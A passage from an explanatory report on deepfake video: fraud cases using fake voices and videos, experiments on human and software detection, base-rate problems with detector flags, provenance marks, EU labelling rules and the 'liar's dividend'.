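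Also in 2025, I2VGuard extended the idea to generators that turn a photo into a video. Its alterations are meant to spoil the video's movement as well as its appearance. It has the same difficulty with generators that its designers didn't anticipate. These methods also protect only the copies a person has altered, not the school photo her parents posted ten years ago or the holiday clip on a friend's phone.

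## Fake footage that deceives viewers

Altering photographs can at best make a likeness worse, and a fraudster may not need a good one. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the head of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller using an AI copy of a prominent lawyer's voice then confirmed the instruction, and Molesini had his finance department send the money. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) puts the theft at €95 million, of which the authorities later recovered roughly €53 million.

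Reuters mentions no video. Molesini relied on a name he trusted, a convincing voice, and confirmation from a second person.

A video adds a face to these reasons for belief but doesn't replace them, so face similarity measures only part of what a viewer has to judge. Suppose a woman receives a fake video of her brother saying he is stranded in Lisbon and needs €2,000. If it comes from his hacked account while he is on holiday in Portugal, she may pay even if his smile is slightly wrong. If he is in the room with her, even a perfect likeness won't fool her.

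People also seldom look for a forgery when they have no reason to expect one. *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, a 2022 pilot study, showed some students a lecture with a deepfaked instructor and others the original. When asked what the study was about, none of the students suggested that the instructor had been manipulated. They rated the fake's picture quality 3.67 out of 7 and the original's 3.58.

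### A prime minister in an advert

*Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) describes how Judy Skene, an 86-year-old Canadian, lost more than $900,000. In the summer of 2025 she saw a Facebook advert in which the prime minister, Mark Carney, seemed to promise that the Bank of Canada would back a $350 investment. She signed up and paid, and a caller told her that her money had already tripled. Over the next few months she invested everything she had, including $300,000 from a mortgage on her flat, while a fake account showed her balance almost doubling. She told CTV News that the conversations stopped after her final payment.

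The video, in which the fake Carney asked for only $350, got her to start. Carney had once been governor of the Bank of Canada, which made the promise sound more plausible than it would have from a film star. The phone calls and the false account then persuaded her to hand over the rest, and they might have worked just as well on someone who had answered a written advert.

Another Canadian, Deborah Friesen, saw a similar advert while watching craft videos. "It looked exactly like Mark Carney, it was Mark Carney," she said. CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026) gives her loss as $83,000 in the headline and $13,000 in the text.

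Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues found more than 40 Facebook pages running such adverts during Canada's 2025 election campaign (*Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*). Many imitated news reports from broadcasters such as CBC and CTV. Meta, which owns Facebook, doesn't allow real news on its platforms in Canada, so users couldn't easily compare the fake bulletins with genuine ones on Facebook.

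Financial losses from fake videos are hard to measure. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre reported $103 million lost to cryptocurrency investment scams by mid-July 2025 (CP24, 2025), but many of those scams may not have used deepfakes. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. Those complaints cover copied voices as well as video, and they leave out victims who never realised that AI was involved.

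### Colleagues, relatives and local figures

Carney has given interviews for many years, so forgers could have imitated him with older methods that need a lot of footage. A generator that learns a face from two seconds of video lets them imitate almost anybody, including a private person who was filmed once on holiday.

Fakes of private people also spread differently. Journalists may check a strange video of a prime minister within hours, and his office can deny it. If someone sends 30 parents a fake video of a scout leader, nobody is likely to check it, and some parents may act on it before he hears about it. But the parents know him, so they may notice words he never uses, and they can phone him.

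In 2025 Singapore's police described a fraud that used fake colleagues on a video call. The finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer, then joined a Zoom call with what appeared to be the chief executive and other managers. The director transferred more than US$499,000. The fraudsters then asked for another US$1.4 million, which exposed the fraud, and the police recovered the first payment with help from Hong Kong.

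The police didn't say how much footage the fraudsters had, and it may have been plenty, since senior managers often appear in company videos. So the case shows that a fake colleague can deceive someone on a call, but not that the fraudsters copied a face from a few seconds of film. Documented frauds using a generated video of a relative who isn't a public figure seem to be much rarer than frauds using a relative's copied voice. That may be because a phone call is easier to fake and people expect a frightened relative to sound a little odd.

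Fakes of local figures can do damage even when nobody asks for money. In January 2024 a recording spread of a Maryland head teacher seeming to make racist remarks, and he received threats. Police later concluded that a colleague had made it with AI. This fake, too, was audio only, and it worked because people who knew the school could imagine the conversation happening there.

Ordinary people already appear in altered videos. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, describes TikTok users who changed real arrest videos so that police officers seemed to kiss and grope the women they were arresting. Most viewers had presumably never seen these people before, so they could judge only whether the scene looked real, not whether the likeness was accurate. Much of the footage was real, and a viewer who looked up the arrest would find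 that it had happened.

### What a fraud victim can claim

Carney may have a claim over the use of his likeness, and the NO FAKES Act would create one for people in his position in the United States. Skene has no such claim, because nobody used her likeness. She can sue the fraudsters for deceit, since they knowingly told her something false and she lost money by relying on it. But she would have to find them first, and she could recover money only if they still had some that a court could reach.

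Some countries let victims recover money from a bank instead. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 per claim when fraudsters trick them into sending money. The scheme covers only payments between British accounts, so it wouldn't help someone who sent money abroad or moved it through her own cryptocurrency account. Canada had no comparable scheme when Skene lost her savings.

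Mohit Rajhans, a media consultant, told CTV News that social media companies should be accountable for these adverts because they earn money from them. In June 2024, an American appeals court let users who had lost money through scam adverts pursue Meta, but only for breaking its own promises to them about such adverts. The same month, an American judge let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest pursue Meta for misuse of his likeness in fake adverts. Neither ruling decided that Meta had to pay.

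### Whether people can tell generated video from real

To test this, researchers usually show people a mix of real and generated clips and ask them which is which. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) took 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or an audience. They had software describe each clip and gave the descriptions to seven recent generators. Three of the generators also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip.

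An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session they judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake. A third of the clips came from the new collection and the rest from two older ones, whose fakes were made largely by swapping or animating faces. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections but only 52.6% in the new one. They recognised 73% to 76% of the real clips in each collection. Because the same people judged all three collections, the difference in detection rates is good evidence that the newer fakes are harder to spot.

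The volunteers could still distinguish generated clips from real ones to some extent, despite the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*. They called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, which looks like chance on its own, but they called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference, the two rates would have been about the same. Overall, they were right about 64% of the time.

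The viewers did much worse when the generator started from a frame of the real person, which is closer to what a forger with a photograph would do. They caught about 35% of the fakes from the three generators that worked this way. For one of these, the openly released LTX 2.3, they caught 25.2%, almost the same as the rate at which they wrongly suspected real clips, so they could barely tell its videos from real ones.

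Other experiments used different material:

- *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) collected 780 judgments of real and deepfake videos from 195 people. They were almost exactly as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.
- *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had three reviewers judge each of 17,850 videos, which covered events such as disasters. They could answer "uncertain", which didn't count as correct.
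- Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips of varied scenes. They had compressed the clips to imitate repeated posting on social media.

| Study | Fakes judged correctly | Real videos judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60% | 72% |
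| Shykula and colleagues, new collection | 53% | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues | 45% | 67% |

The order of the rows doesn't show a trend, because the videos and tasks differ. The last result also comes from only 22 clips, so a few unusually hard ones could have lowered it considerably. Still, the specialists in that experiment did no better than the undergraduates (52% correct versus 55%).

All the participants knew that some clips might be fake, which people scrolling on a phone usually don't. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, tested how much this matters. One group saw a deepfake and four real videos without a warning, and they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos. Another group was warned that at least one video was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of them flagged just the deepfake, and nearly half also flagged other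 videos. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious without making them much better at telling which video was fake.

#### Whether knowing the person helps

Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements while they watched silent videos of real celebrities, face swaps and human lookalikes. The viewers recognised the lookalikes as impostors 95% of the time. They accepted 27% of the face swaps as genuine, and 32% when they already knew the celebrity's face, so familiarity didn't protect them. Their brain activity and eye movements didn't differ significantly between real videos and face swaps, but did between real videos and lookalikes.

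Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, found a similar problem with still pictures. But people know a film star's face less well than the face of someone they have lived with for years. No participants in these experiments judged a video of a close relative, and the clips in two of the main experiments had no sound. The experiments therefore don't show how well a fake made from a few seconds of film would deceive the people who know its subject best.

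### Detection software

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake video a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had come across online in 2024 and flagged as possibly fake. The media came from 88 websites and included 45 hours of video. Three openly available video detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on this footage, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 on the collections their developers used. The best commercial video detector was right 78% of the time. This was probably a harder test than an ordinary sample of online video, because people tend to flag videos they can't judge for themselves. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested academic and government detectors on political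 deepfakes from social media, and the best video score was 0.74.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 newer detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them generated or altered. They re-encoded each video up to 20 times, copying the settings of services such as TikTok and WhatsApp. The best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1% of the fakes when it wrongly flagged only 1% of the real videos.

WaveRep looks for faint patterns that generators leave in the fine detail of a picture. It scored 0.93 on the same videos before re-encoding and close to 0.5 after five rounds, because compression discards fine detail. Another detector, D3, measures how the picture changes from frame to frame. Re-encoding barely affected it, but it scored only about 0.69 even before that, and at its normal setting it flagged 44% of the real videos as fake. It wrongly flagged an even larger share of real videos with shifting autofocus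 or low-light grain, which many phone videos have.

Training detectors on newer videos can help. Shykula and colleagues retrained a detector built on old face manipulations, using videos from one recent generator. Its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although the training data included no Veo videos. But its score on another generator, Kling 3.0, fell slightly, and when they retrained it on a different generator's videos instead, its average score across all the generators tested fell. A detector's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect videos from generators released later.

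People may still spot fakes better than software in some cases. In *Is this real?*, they beat the algorithm on deepfake videos, though they had more trouble with still images. People with stronger internet skills and more analytical thinking did best. People can also phone the person in the video to check, which software that looks only at pixels cannot do.

### Why most flagged videos can be real

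Even a much better detector would accuse many innocent people if it checked everything. Suppose that 1 video in 1,000 on a website is fake, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both fake and real videos. In a million videos, this gives:

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

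The chance that a flagged video is fake is

950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9%. Roughly 98 in every 100 flagged videos are real. The detector makes the same proportion of mistakes on both kinds, but there are 999 times as many real videos for it to make them on.

A flag still raises the chance that a video is fake from 0.1% to 1.9%, which could justify human review but not automatic removal. For half of the flagged videos to be fake, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 real videos while still catching 95% of the fakes. WaveRep, at the setting that Liu and colleagues used, would catch 141 of the 1,000 fakes and flag 9,990 real videos, so only about 1.4% of the videos it flagged would be fake.

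A detector's flags are more reliable when somebody already has a good reason to suspect the videos it checks. If half of the videos that a newspaper sends to a specialist are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time will be right about 95% of those it flags. The same detector can be useful to a newsroom but a nuisance on a platform that checks every upload, because a smaller share of those videos is fake and so a larger share of its flags is wrong.

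### Marks that show where a video came from

A provenance mark avoids some of these problems because software doesn't have to guess from a video's appearance whether it is fake. The maker of the camera or generator adds information to the video when it is created, and other people check for it later.

C2PA is a standard for signed records, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works like this:

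1. A camera or generator computes a digital fingerprint of the video, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It adds a record of what made the video and when, then signs both with a secret key.
3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the fingerprint still fits.

A C2PA record is easy to remove, even though a valid signature is very hard to forge. The record is stored alongside the picture, so it is lost if someone films the screen or saves the video with software that doesn't keep it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it wasn't real.

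SynthID, from Google DeepMind, marks a video by changing the pixels of each frame too slightly for people to see. One neural network adds the pattern and another detects it. Google designed the mark to survive cropping and ordinary compression, and users can upload a video to Gemini to check for it. The mark is harder to lose than a C2PA record, but the check finds only videos from Google's tools or from others that use the same mark.

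A mark that passes the check is strong evidence of where a video came from, but it doesn't settle whether the event happened. Using an AI tool to brighten the sky in a genuine film of a protest may add a mark to it, and a camera that signs its footage will also sign footage of an actor wearing a false beard.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence. Most real videos have no mark, and neither do videos from an open generator such as Wan if the person running it leaves the mark out. Suppose 30% of fakes still carry a readable mark when viewers see them and no real videos do. If 1 video in 1,000 is fake, finding no mark lowers the chance that a video is fake only to about 0.7 in 1,000. A missing mark also gives no reason to think a video is fake.

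#### The EU's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark their output so that machines can detect that it is artificial. Anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake in the course of their work must visibly label it as artificial. If the video is plainly satire or fiction, they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

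These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment that introduced the ban on nudification apps set a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for suppliers to add the machine-readable marks if their generators were already on the market.

The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use applies here too, so a man who makes a fake of his cousin for fun needn't label it. The person behind a fake Carney advert must, but a labelling rule won't deter someone who is stealing an old woman's savings. Labels could even help him a little, because viewers who get used to seeing them on generated videos may trust unlabelled videos more than they should. In experiments published in 2020 by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the ones without warnings.

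### Searching for one's own face

Takedown laws leave people to find fakes of themselves, but YouTube's likeness detection tool searches on their behalf. YouTube opened the tool in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos. It began extending access to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026.

To use YouTube's system, a person submits an identity document and a short video of her face. The system looks for her face in uploaded videos and shows her the matches, and she can then ask YouTube to remove any fakes. The matches may include real clips of her, so she has to identify which videos are fake. This suits the problem better than a general detector does, because she knows whether she ever advertised a cryptocurrency and doesn't need to examine the footage for signs of fakery.

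But she has to give the company her face to find out who else is using it. That creates another store of facial data, which she may reasonably not want if she worries about people copying her face. The search also can't find fakes on other services or in private messages, and at its launch it didn't look for copied voices. It would not have helped Molesini, and it protects a scout leader only if he signs up before someone fakes him and the fake is posted on YouTube.

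### Dismissing real footage as fake

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone recorded doing wrong can more easily claim that the recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article in the *California Law Review*. The liar gains if enough people become unsure whether the recording is real, so he doesn't have to make a fake or prove anything.

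People have already tried to dismiss real recordings as fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's cars might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument. In September 2025, President Trump suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already said it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

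The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such claims work. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the *American Political Science Review*, they showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some people then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally round. Other people read an apology or saw no response.

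Among people who had read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did. The claims had little or no effect on people who had watched a video of it. The researchers also found no fall in general trust in the media.

The experiments found a liar's dividend for written reports, but they offer little support for the usual worry, that a politician could escape blame for a genuine video by calling it fake. People may have trusted what they saw. However, researchers ran these surveys before convincing generated video was widely available, and viewers in 2026 have better reasons to doubt a real clip. Shykula and colleagues' volunteers wrongly called about a quarter of real clips fake. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with current viewers to find out whether falsely denying a real video still does little to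 help a politician.

Detection software could make these denials easier. Suppose a politician's staff run a genuine video through ten detectors, each of which wrongly flags 5% of real videos. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would call the video fake would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The real chance is probably lower, because detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes. But his staff need only one result to show reporters, and they can leave out the other nine.
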